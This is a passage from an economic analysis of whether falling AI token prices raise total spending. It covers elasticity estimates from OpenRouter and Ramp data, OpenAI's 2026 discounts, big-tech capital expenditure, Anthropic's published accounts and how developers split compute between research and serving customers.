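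Suppose an album would once have brought in $250,000 and cost $200,000 to record, distribute and promote. File sharing cuts the expected revenue to $100,000. At the old cost, nobody would pay to make the album. But if the cost also falls to $50,000, the album earns the same $50,000 profit as before.

The study cannot separate the effects of file sharing and cheaper production, because they arrived at about the same time. The same point appears in AcaWiki's summary of an earlier paper by Waldfogel. With cheaper production and no file sharing, there might have been even more good music. The study therefore shows that the supply of good music survived a collapse in revenue, but not that the lost revenue had no effect.

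Musicians also have reasons to keep working when recordings earn little. They can make money from concerts, and many would write songs for nothing. AI researchers may work out of curiosity or for reputation, but they still need money for a large training run.

The music result applies best to small AI models. A university or start-up can train a useful specialised model for much less than it would have cost a few years ago, so it can continue with little revenue. Frontier developers' costs are rising, because they spend most of the savings from cheaper compute on larger models and more experiments.

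## Usage data and price cuts in the AI market

Sales records from the AI market offer a more direct test than evidence from vaccines or hard disks. Online marketplaces record how many tokens customers buy each day and what they pay, so anyone can see whether use rose after a price cut. Working out how much of the increase the price cut caused is much harder.

As with the November 2026 figures, some of the growth would have happened even if prices had not changed, because models improved and people found more uses for them.

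The growth in use therefore has two components:

Growth in use = underlying growth × (old price ÷ new price)^e

Here e is the elasticity, and underlying growth is the part of growth unrelated to price. Nobody can observe underlying growth directly, and underestimating it makes demand look more sensitive to price than it is.

Underlying growth can be very fast while customers are new. In Ramp's data on American businesses, a typical firm's AI spending grows an average of 23.6% a month in its first year (Kharazian, 2026, *Addressing myths on business AI spend*), which compounds to almost 13-fold over 12 months. By the eighteenth month, growth slows to 6.8% a month. Price cuts may explain some of the early growth, but most of it seems to come from firms learning what AI is good for.

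### Different prices for the same model

Comparing companies that sell the same model removes the effect of better models, because quality stays the same when one seller cuts its price and the others don't. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for open-weight models on OpenRouter. The number of companies selling model output there rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the most popular models.

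The researchers collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter's website and fitted this equation to 32,539 daily observations:

log(tokens) = −e × log(price) + service quality + fixed effects

Service quality covers a seller's speed, its delay before answering and the amount of text it accepts. The fixed effects remove lasting differences between sellers, such as reliability, and anything that affected every seller of a model on the same day, such as the launch of a rival model. This isolates the response to a change in one seller's price relative to the others.

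The estimated elasticity was 1.11. With a standard error of 0.22, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5.

Without removing differences between models, the estimate was only 0.55, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. The same problem affects *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. It concluded that demand was inelastic overall, partly because customers heavily used expensive models such as Claude Sonnet. But those customers may have chosen Claude Sonnet for its quality, and they might still have bought more of it if the price had been lower.

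An elasticity of 1.11 is almost certainly too high for the market as a whole, because some of a seller's new customers come from its rivals. Suppose two companies each sell 100 billion tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 112 billion, while the other's sales drop to 91 billion. The first company's elasticity is about 1.1, but total sales rise by only 3 billion tokens. If both companies cut their prices by 10%, each gains 12 billion tokens from its own cut and loses 9 billion to the other's. Total sales rise by 3%, so the market-wide elasticity is about 0.3.

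Some of the measured switching comes from OpenRouter's software, which takes price into account when customers let it choose a seller for them. This can make customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Demand could also look less sensitive than it is if sellers cut prices when they are losing customers, because low prices would then coincide with weak sales.

Demirer and colleagues concluded that cheaper tokens were unlikely to raise total spending in the short run, but they did not rule out an increase over longer periods. A company that notices a price cut may take months to decide to build a customer-service system around AI, and longer to get it working. Daily data do not capture this delayed response, or the redesign of products around cheap tokens that Zhang and Zhang described.

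OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that many are young software companies that can change models easily. The researchers also had data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, whose customers probably include more established businesses. More than half of the firms on Azure used a single model in any given month, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their use. Sellers may therefore find it harder to win customers from one another outside OpenRouter.

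### Spending the savings on better models

The average price customers paid on OpenRouter hardly changed in 2025, even though the price of any given level of performance fell sharply. Demirer and colleagues found that it stayed close to $1 per million tokens of input, the text customers send, and ranged from about $2 to $4 per million tokens of output, the text the model writes. Customers mostly used the savings to get better answers, and the median score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index of capability over the year.

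This is good for developers because customers who upgrade keep paying as much per token as before. But few customers wanted the best model. In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7, while 90% of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. Customers' needs also depended on their work. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, and translators used models that averaged 0.32 and cost only $0.17 per million input tokens.

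A later version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* uses only the OpenRouter data, and its abstract does not mention the elasticity. According to an extract in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the paper compares AI with personal computers and smartphones, which also got much better as their prices fell.

New model releases also provide evidence on whether cheaper AI creates new demand. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 at about the same price as its predecessor, use of the older model fell by almost as many tokens as the new one gained. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap model released the same month, seemed to increase total use. These are only before-and-after comparisons, so a new customer joining OpenRouter in the week of a release could have produced the same pattern.

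### OpenAI's summer discounts

OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 were closer to an experiment. The company launched three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, on 9 July. From 27 July to 14 August, customers on OpenRouter could buy Terra and Luna at half price. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, which raised the total discounts on OpenRouter to 60% and 90%. Sol stayed at full price until 17 August.

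The table compares average daily use during the promotion with average daily use from 8 to 26 July. The figures come from OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. The last two columns assume that the full discount applied throughout and that nothing else changed.

| Model | Discount | Use | Elasticity | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.1 | 1.4 times |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 1.9 | 2.2 times |
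| Sol | None | 1.1 times | – | 1.1 times |

Sol's small increase suggests that growing interest in GPT-5.6 was not the main reason for the surge in Terra and Luna. The comparison is imperfect because some customers who would have used Sol may have switched to the discounted models.

Terra and Luna's combined share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. OpenRouter attributed about three-quarters of the gain to other developers, whose share fell from 92.9% to 87.6%, and the rest to other OpenAI models. However, a company can lose market share without losing sales. If total use grew by 6%, other developers sold about as many tokens as before, and about four-fifths of the additional Terra and Luna use was new.

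Use of other developers' models rose slowly during the promotion. But paid use of OpenRouter grew by an average of about 9% a week in 2026. At that rate, use of other developers' models would normally have risen by about a quarter between the midpoints of the earlier period and the promotion. If it rose much less, OpenAI probably took customers that other developers would otherwise have won. The figures show a strong response to the discounts, but not how much of it was new demand.

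The promotion's lasting effect is also unclear. More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the promotion. In the six days afterwards, 32% of them used the models again, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. Yet average daily use was 38% higher than during the promotion. In a post about the results, OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers.

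Both models had just doubled in price, although OpenAI's list-price cuts stayed in place and Luna still cost 80% less than at launch and Terra 20% less. Usage rose after the increase, more likely because some large customers had tested the models at a discount and then began to use them in earnest than because higher prices increased demand. A temporary price cut can therefore have a lasting effect on sales, but six days of data are not enough to measure that effect.

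### A year of falling prices on OpenRouter

Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold, spending rose 7.6-fold, and the average price fell by 83%, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The figures are consistent, since 44 times the tokens at 17% of the price comes to about 7.5 times the spending. If nothing but the price had changed, the elasticity would be:

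e = log(44) ÷ log(1 ÷ 0.17) = 2.1

The next table shows how the result depends on underlying growth.

| Growth in use at unchanged prices | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| 3-fold | 1.5 |
| 5-fold | 1.2 |
| 7.5-fold | 1.0 |
| 15-fold | 0.6 |

The price cuts increased spending only if use would have grown less than about 7.5-fold without them.

The average price was stable in the previous year, so growth in that year gives a rough idea of what underlying growth might have been. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) puts total use at 127 trillion tokens from December 2024 to November 2025, an average of 2.4 trillion a week. In the first week of December 2025, use was 5.4 trillion tokens. If growth was steady, use was growing about 6.5-fold a year, or fivefold over the 45 weeks of the 2026 series. Taking that as the underlying growth gives an elasticity of about 1.2.

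Underlying growth may well have been faster in 2026. Automated agents, which call a model many times to complete one task, increased their share of OpenRouter's tokens from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. If better models mainly caused this shift, the elasticity could easily have been below one.

OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell during the year, from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth quarter up to mid-November. It is tempting to conclude that customers became less sensitive to price. But a measure that ignores underlying growth will also fall if price cuts get larger:

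Measured elasticity = e + log(underlying growth) ÷ log(old price ÷ new price)

When the price barely changes, the last term divides ordinary growth by a very small number, so it can be very large. In the following illustration, the true elasticity is always 0.8, and use would grow by 60% a quarter if prices stayed the same.

| Fall in price during the quarter | Growth in use | Measured elasticity | Growth in spending |
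|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 5.3 | 57% |
| 45% | 158% | 1.6 | 42% |
| 70% | 319% | 1.2 | 26% |

The measured elasticity falls almost exactly as OpenRouter's did, although customers' sensitivity to price never changes. It is also above one in every quarter, even though each price cut makes spending lower than it would have been without the cut.

The most recent figures are harder for optimists to explain. In the four weeks to mid-November, use was 39% higher than in the previous four weeks but spending was flat, so the average price fell by 28%. If the price fall caused all of the growth in use, the price elasticity of demand was one. If use would have grown by 15% anyway, the elasticity was about 0.6.

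*Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) overstates the decline in OpenRouter's elasticity when it describes it as falling ever closer to zero. At an elasticity of zero, a 28% price cut would have reduced spending by 28%. By late November, use was 52 times its early January level and spending was 8.4 times its early January level, so spending had not permanently stopped growing. Still, OpenRouter acknowledges that spending has lagged behind use since early October, and suggests customers may be managing their costs more carefully.

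### When the average price falls without a price cut

Much of the fall in OpenRouter's average price came from changes in usage rather than lower prices for the same service. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenRouter's findings, the reuse of stored input explained 33% of the decline. Customers' shift to cheaper open-weight models explained 28%, and a larger share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens, explained 16%. New models with lower launch prices explained only about 3%.

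Stored input matters so much because agents usually resend all their earlier instructions, files and results to the model at each step of a task. The seller can keep this text in a cache, a temporary store, and charge far less for reading it again. On OpenRouter, a new input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one.

Suppose an agent reads the same 100,000 tokens of text at each step. New input costs $0.80 per million tokens, and cached input costs $0.10. One step costs 8 cents. Ten steps cost 17 cents, with 8 cents for the first reading and 9 cents for the other nine. The agent uses ten times as many tokens, and the average price falls from $0.80 to $0.17 per million. The usual calculation gives an elasticity of 1.5, although the seller has not changed any price.

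In early January, tokens on OpenRouter cost $1.00 per million for agent use and $0.82 for human use. By November, the prices had fallen to $0.12 for agent use and $0.41 for human use. Agents accounted for 79% of tokens that month but only 54% of spending. A 44-fold increase in tokens therefore doesn't mean that customers got 44 times as much useful work.

Cached tokens also cost the seller less to provide, so charging less for them does not necessarily reduce the money available for research, whereas cutting profit margins does.

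### What businesses spend

Ramp's customers are more like ordinary businesses than OpenRouter's are. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens 2026, with Kharazian) found that their token use follows the working week, much like their other card spending. Sunday's share of weekly tokens dropped from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. This suggests that few of these businesses leave agents working around the clock. It is consistent with OpenRouter's figures for agents, since an employee may start an agent on Monday morning and supervise it all day.

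Roytburg reported that the average price these businesses paid fell from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens between March and early September. In October the price fell by a further 21% in about a month, while spending rose by 1.65% (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). If both figures cover the same purchases, token use rose by about 29%. That implies a price elasticity of 1.1 if use would otherwise have stayed flat, or 0.7 if it would have grown by 10% anyway. In November spending rose by only 0.6%, although Thanksgiving may have held it back.

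The top 1% of businesses provide 80% of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. In October, the median firm in this group spent $10,200 per employee on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm overall. The response to a price cut therefore depends heavily on a few technology and finance companies, many of them funded by venture capital. If investors became cautious, these companies could spend less regardless of token prices.

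Some signs point to new demand beyond programming. Customer support grew from 0.8% of classified AI spending in June to 13.3% in October, while engineering teams' spending fell from its summer peak. Cheaper models may have made customer-service chatbots worthwhile, which is how Jevons expected lower prices to increase demand. So far, new uses have grown just enough to keep total spending rising slowly.

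The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz calculated a much higher elasticity from Ramp's data, with a 1% fall in price leading to 4.3% more token use (Tunguz 2026, *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*). But the figures behind this estimate are inconsistent. The average price should equal spending divided by tokens, so the table shows the price change implied by the spending and token figures.

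| Data | Tokens | Spending | Reported price change | Implied price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, January to mid-November 2026 | 44 times | 7.6 times | −83% | −83% |
| OpenRouter, January to late November 2026 | 52 times | 8.4 times | −84% | −84% |
| Ramp, main comparison in Tunguz | 11.1 times | 4.7 times | −43% | −58% |
| Ramp, January 2025 to November 2026 | 85 times | 29 times | −54% | −66% |

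The series may cover different customers or purchases. With the implied price change of 58%, the elasticity in Tunguz's main comparison drops from 4.3 to 2.8, and the lower figure is still calculated as if all growth in use were a response to price. Ramp's data also leave out direct contracts with large companies and sales through cloud marketplaces, where, as Tunguz notes, Anthropic earns nearly half its revenue.

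Silicon Data's LLM Token Expenditure Index cannot be checked in this way, because it tracks the price per million tokens, not total spending. Its name has caused some confusion. In June, Fortune (2026) cited the index when it reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, and quoted an economist who called this "Jevons paradox in action". The index had in fact shown a doubling in the average price paid. Total spending may well have risen too, but the index does not measure it.

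The Chinese financial journalist 叶 writes in *Token烧不动了？* that the index weights prices by spending. If customers buy 9 million tokens at $10 per million and 10 million at $1 per million, they spend $100 on 19 million tokens, an average of $5.26 per million. Weighting each price by its share of spending gives an average of $9.10, because 90% of the money is spent on the more expensive model. Multiplying that average by the number of tokens would overstate spending by more than 70%.

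The index fell to 97 cents at the end of August, less than half its summer high, as 金融界's *Token支出指数创下历史新低 自峰值已腰斩* (2026) reported. Silicon Data treats the index as a sign of how much customers are willing to pay, according to 李's *AI Token支出指数跌近20%，用户边际付费意愿或现降温迹象*. A fall could mean that buyers have reached their limit, or that they can now get what they need from a cheaper model. The difference matters to developers because customers who switch to a cheaper model may spend the savings on more AI.

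### The price war of 2026

OpenAI cut its prices more than Anthropic did. From the beginning of August to early September, the average price Ramp's customers paid fell by 38% for OpenAI's models, to 48 cents per million tokens, and by 22% for Anthropic's, to 90 cents. OpenAI needed to sell 61% more tokens to keep its revenue unchanged, and Anthropic needed to sell 28% more.

OpenAI gained a larger share of tokens but has not clearly gained more money. In October businesses on Ramp spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's models than in September and 0.5% more on Anthropic's. In November spending on OpenAI fell by 6.2%, while spending on Anthropic rose by 5.5%. Anthropic can charge nearly twice as much, which suggests that some customers still pay for quality, but Kharazian told Fortune that this advantage was shrinking.

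Opinions differ on whether businesses are also moving to simpler models. In September Kharazian attributed the falling average price both to price cuts and to customers choosing cheaper models, but by December considered price cuts the better explanation. Frontier models, which Kharazian defines as those costing more than $15 per million output tokens, account for 25% of a firm's AI spending soon after it starts buying AI and 64% by the twenty-first month. Their share of spending across all firms rose slightly in October, to 69.5%.

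If Kharazian is right, developers can't expect customers to make up for a price cut by moving to more expensive models, since many have already done so. Roytburg reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like large customers to pay for completed work instead of by the token. That would make prices harder to compare, and OpenAI would keep any savings from using fewer tokens.

SpaceX's AI business had 6.3% of Ramp's customers in October, up from 4.1% a month earlier. Kharazian expects this competition to put further pressure on both companies' prices.

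### How much business open-weight models have taken

Open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 31% at the beginning of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the revenue, so they earned about ten times as much per token as open-weight models.

The marketplace run by the software company Vercel shows a similar shift. In August, open-weight models processed 56% of its tokens, a majority for the first time, and the average price per token fell by 23.2% (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

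In Ramp's data, open-weight models account for only about 1% of business AI spending. Part of the difference from OpenRouter comes from counting dollars instead of tokens, and Ramp's figure excludes companies that run the models on their own machines. But even measured by spending, open-weight models' share on OpenRouter is about 25 times as high, which reflects how different the two companies' customers are.

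The sources also have commercial interests. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit, and both OpenRouter and Vercel benefit if companies think they need a marketplace with many models. The payments company Stripe, which promoted OpenRouter's findings in *What 3.13 quadrillion tokens processed on OpenRouter show about the AI economy* (2026), lists OpenRouter among its products. These interests are a reason to be careful about extending the figures to the whole market, though they don't make the figures wrong.

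Open-weight models' share has also gone down before. On OpenRouter it rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and was back at 25% by December, after a cheap programming model from xAI became popular, according to Demirer and colleagues. (OpenRouter's own figure for early December was 31%, so the two sources count somewhat differently.)

Open-weight models can reduce the revenue of developers such as OpenAI even if few businesses use them. Kharazian compares them to budget airlines, which limit what larger airlines can charge on the same routes. If OpenAI halves its prices to keep a customer, it loses half the revenue from that customer, but the usage figures for open-weight models don't change. Anyone can sell open-weight models, so their developers may not earn enough to replace the research funding lost to price cuts.

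### What optimists and sceptics can claim

Optimists can point out that spending on OpenRouter rose more than eightfold in less than a year while the average price fell by 84%. Anthropic's revenue grew even faster, rising 13.6-fold from a year earlier to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Existing customers contributed to this growth, spending about nine times as much as before. Tunguz notes that Anthropic's quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% after Claude Opus 4.5 made tasks cheaper in November 2025. Optimists can add that recent price cuts may take a year or more to have their full effect.

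However, Opus 4.5 was also a better model, and it arrived just before agents began to take over OpenRouter's traffic. Anthropic's growth therefore shows that customers will pay much more for more useful AI, but not that they will buy much more because it is cheaper. In *Jevons or Bust*, a16z, a venture capital firm that is generally enthusiastic about AI, asks whether lower prices are driving demand and answers that it "seems like it, but it's a little hard to tell".

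The sceptics' best evidence is that spending on both OpenRouter and Ramp almost stopped growing in the autumn, while use kept rising rapidly. AI was still improving and businesses were still finding uses for it, so spending should have risen even if prices had stayed the same. On this reading, the price cuts reduced revenue growth. This is consistent with the elasticity of close to one that Demirer and colleagues found among competing sellers, since the elasticity of the whole market should be lower.

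The sceptics have the stronger case for the short run, but it rests on only a few months of data. Customers may have been cutting back in those months after some companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible in the spring. If so, spending could start growing again once they have eliminated the waste. Until then, developers will need cheaper ways of serving customers, or more money from investors, to keep increasing their research budgets.

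## Investment figures and company accounts

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build many of the data centres that AI developers rent. Together they spent about $150 billion on capital expenditure in 2023 and expect to spend almost five times as much in 2026. The table compares this spending with cash from operations, the money left from sales after a company has paid its suppliers, staff and taxes. The figures are rounded totals from the companies' accounts.

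| Year | Capital expenditure | Cash from operations | Spending as a share of that cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $150 billion | $360 billion | 42% |
| 2024 | $250 billion | $460 billion | 54% |
| 2025 | $410 billion | $580 billion | 71% |

The four companies spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Fitzgerald, and third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year, which leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

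These totals overstate spending on AI because they include Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. They also include some leased equipment that the companies pay for over several years, so the percentages are approximate.

### Where the money comes from

Until 2025, the four companies' cash from operations more than covered their capital expenditure. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five largest technology companies' AI spending now exceeds their cash from operations. They have to cover the difference from savings, by borrowing or by selling shares.

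Borrowing had already increased by late 2025. That October, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and arranged about $27 billion for a data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the construction was funded by debt, because companies don't record which money paid for what. If a company earns $100 billion in cash, borrows $10 billion, spends $80 billion on data centres and buys back $30 billion of its own shares, the loan could have gone towards either the data centres or the buyback. Issuing new shares also helps fund construction indirectly. The four companies gave employees around $70 billion in shares in 2024, and would have had less cash for data centres if they had paid those employees in cash instead.

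Some of the debt is also on other companies' books. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Anthropic is leasing about $161 billion of equipment in deals tied to the chip designer Broadcom, which has sought $60 billion in loans to fund its chips.

Adding AI developers' compute bills to the cloud companies' capital expenditure would count some chips twice. When Google buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase appears in Google's capital expenditure and the rent in Anthropic's costs.

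Capital expenditure does not measure research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined. The leading developers together did not use most of that compute.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. The next table draws on Sacra's *Anthropic*, Parekh (2026) in *AI*, and Dina's account of the 2025 results. Some of the quarterly figures are the difference between two published totals.

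| | 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $7.3 billion | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | $1.60 | $0.72 | $0.48 | $0.58 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$8.1 billion | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

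Anthropic went from spending far more on compute than it earned to spending about half of what it earned. The improvement stopped in the third quarter, when each additional dollar of revenue came with about 80 cents of additional compute spending.

The headlines gave much larger losses, including $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $94 billion of that is an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that investors could exchange for shares, and the value of what it owed them grew as the company's value rose. The charge didn't involve any cash payment, and the company's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over those nine months, partly because it paid employees in shares.

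OpenAI is still private and has not published comparable accounts. News reports put its revenue at $3.7 billion in 2024 and about $13 billion in 2025, roughly 3.5 times as much. Anthropic's costs fell relative to its revenue, but its revenue grew much faster than OpenAI's, so OpenAI's costs may not have fallen in the same way.

Total compute costs include research, so they do not show what it costs to serve customers. Anthropic's prospectus breaks down the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent less than about 18 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute for serving customers. The full cost of serving is higher because it also includes customer support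 and payments to the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models.

### Whether current models pay for the next one

By a rough estimate from its first-half figures, Anthropic's sales of existing models came close to paying for the development of new ones. Suppose serving customers took $3 billion of compute, the most that is consistent with the prospectus, and research and training took $6 billion. Staff and everything else came to about $8 billion. Revenue of $16.3 billion would then have left $5.3 billion for research and training compute, $0.7 billion less than the assumed $6 billion.

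Now suppose that all of Anthropic's prices had been half as high, while its other costs stayed the same.

| Change in use | Revenue | Compute for serving | Left for research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prices and use | $16.3 billion | $3.0 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Half price, same use | $8.1 billion | $3.0 billion | −$2.9 billion |
| Half price, 1.5 times the use | $12.2 billion | $4.5 billion | −$0.3 billion |
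| Half price, twice the use | $16.3 billion | $6.0 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Half price, 2.6 times the use | $21.2 billion | $7.8 billion | $5.4 billion |

If use rises by only half, sales contribute nothing to research compute, and investors have to pay for all of it. Even if use doubles, research is worse off, because the additional answers need additional chips. To avoid this, use has to rise about 2.6-fold, which requires a price elasticity of demand of about 1.4. Few estimates from usage data are that high after allowing for underlying growth.

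The outcome is better if efficiency causes the price cut. If each answer also takes half as much compute to produce, doubling use restores the full $5.3 billion. Subscriptions would also reduce the effect of a price cut, since they bring in 21% of Anthropic's revenue and that income doesn't fall automatically when the company charges less per token.

So far, Anthropic's price cuts have been much smaller. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. The net loss may have been smaller, because customers may have used the models more in response to lower prices.

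Expensive compute probably added more to Anthropic's operating loss than the price cuts did. The company spent $5 billion in the third quarter on compute bought at short notice, at prices it described as significantly higher than those in its long-term contracts. If the difference was more than about 14%, it cost Anthropic more than the price cuts. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss.

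Anthropic is trying to replace this short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, but long-term contracts make it more vulnerable to falling prices. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at $895.4 billion, extending to 2045, including $69.8 billion due by September 2027. At the end of September, customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. An earlier draft of the prospectus listed $518 billion of commitments, about 80% of which Anthropic either could not cancel or would have to pay regardless of use.

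Sacra estimates that Anthropic's sales had reached a yearly rate of $80 billion by the end of October. If prices halved and use rose by half, that rate would drop to $60 billion, less than the compute payments due over the next year alone. Anthropic could still pay from the $146.6 billion it held in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion by mid-2026 and still had $131 billion. A developer with that much money can survive a long price war, and may give research more compute if it has already paid for chips that customers don't need.

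Investors will keep funding AI only if they expect a return. The International AI Safety Report (2026), written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that weak returns on investment could slow the scaling of AI. This would first affect developers' plans for future data centres, since they have already committed to paying for current ones.

### How developers divide their compute

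Every developer with usable figures uses less than half of its compute to serve customers. The table combines Epoch AI's breakdown of three companies with its separate estimate for OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| Developer | Research and training | Serving customers | Serving as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
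| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 29% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The Chinese figures come from filings. The other two are estimates that rely on news reports, and one can now be checked against Anthropic's prospectus. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, 7% less than the $7.3 billion the company disclosed. Its estimate of total costs was further off, at $9.7 billion compared with the actual $12.7 billion, partly because it started from a reported loss that left out some expenses, such as depreciation.

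MiniMax's revenue exceeded its spending on compute to serve its models by $15 million. This was about a tenth of what it spent on research compute, so investors were paying for nearly all its research.

Final training runs take only a small part of the research budget. Epoch AI concluded that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models. Researchers test many designs at small scale, discard most of them, and repeat work that fails. The cost of the final run therefore understates the full cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million in energy and use of the chips, and that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A company that budgeted only for the final run could copy an existing training recipe but could not pay for the research needed to find a better one.

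The best evidence that developers reinvest efficiency savings in research comes from Anthropic. Serving customers took about 60 cents of each dollar of its revenue in 2025 and less than 18 cents in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, its spending on research compute rose from an average of about $2 billion per half-year to between $4.5 billion and $6 billion.

Over the same period, the money left after paying for the compute used to serve users rose from about $0.9 billion per half-year to $13.3 billion. Very roughly 20 to 30 cents of each additional dollar went to research compute. The rest reduced losses and paid for staff and other costs. By comparison, Finkelstein found that vaccine makers spent about 6 cents more on clinical trials for each additional dollar of expected sales.

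This does not prove that efficiency gains paid for research. Anthropic's revenue grew so quickly that it could have increased its research budget even if the cost of each answer had not fallen. Investors also gave it $111 billion in the first half of 2026, so it would probably have expanded its research anyway.

### Do better algorithms raise spending on compute?

Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that better algorithms would lead companies to spend more on compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had just trained a strong model, V3, with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, and many commentators expected demand for chips to fall.

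One of the two effects the argument relied on was the performance effect described earlier, in which better algorithms make large training runs more attractive. This effect applies only to methods that still work at the largest scale. Epoch AI expected V3's main innovations to do so. A method such as distillation mostly helps others match performance the leaders have already reached.

Under the substitution effect, customers use cheaper AI in place of other things, especially human labour. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly buyers switch from other goods to AI when AI becomes relatively cheaper. If it is above one, total spending on AI rises as AI's price falls. While AI is a small part of the economy, this elasticity is nearly the same as AI's price elasticity of demand.

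Spending has since moved in the direction Epoch AI expected. The four largest cloud companies' capital expenditure rose from $250 billion in 2024 to $410 billion in 2025 and should reach about $730 billion in 2026. Meanwhile, the compute needed for a given level of AI performance kept falling. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill rose about sixfold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, although its compute cost per dollar of revenue fell by four-fifths.

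Companies bought more chips as algorithms became more efficient, which refutes the simple prediction that they would buy fewer. The figures are weaker evidence that the algorithms caused the increase. Spending was already rising rapidly, and companies may have bought more chips because they gained customers, rivals were buying them or investors offered money. Some of the increase in spending in 2026 also came from higher memory prices rather than more computing.

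The evidence for the performance effect is stronger than that for the substitution effect. Developers have put much of their extra compute into research and training, as one would expect if better algorithms made larger experiments more valuable. But in the autumn's usage data, customers bought far more tokens without spending much more, which suggests that the elasticity is close to one or below it. Over a few years, customers may find many more uses for AI, which could make the substitution effect much stronger.

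Epoch AI accepted that spending on AI could shrink relative to the economy, as spending on computing did after 2000, if AI stopped gaining abilities. But it argued that if AI could replace workers in most jobs, spending on compute could approach what companies pay in wages. Wages and other labour income make up about 60% of American GDP, about a hundred times what the country spent on computing hardware when Epoch AI made this argument.

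### How long a chip lasts

When a company buys a chip for $30,000, it subtracts the cost from its profits over the years it expects to use the chip. Accountants call this depreciation. With a six-year life, the yearly cost is $5,000, and with a three-year life it is $10,000. The total is the same, but the longer life makes profits look higher in the first three years.

The assumption matters most while spending is growing quickly. In the following illustration, a company buys chips at the start of each year, and every $100 of chips earns $30 a year after electricity and other running costs.

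| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | $100 billion | $200 billion | $400 billion |
| Earnings after running costs | $30 billion | $90 billion | $210 billion |
| Reported profit with a six-year life | $13 billion | $40 billion | $93 billion |
| Reported profit with a three-year life | −$3 billion | −$10 billion | −$23 billion |

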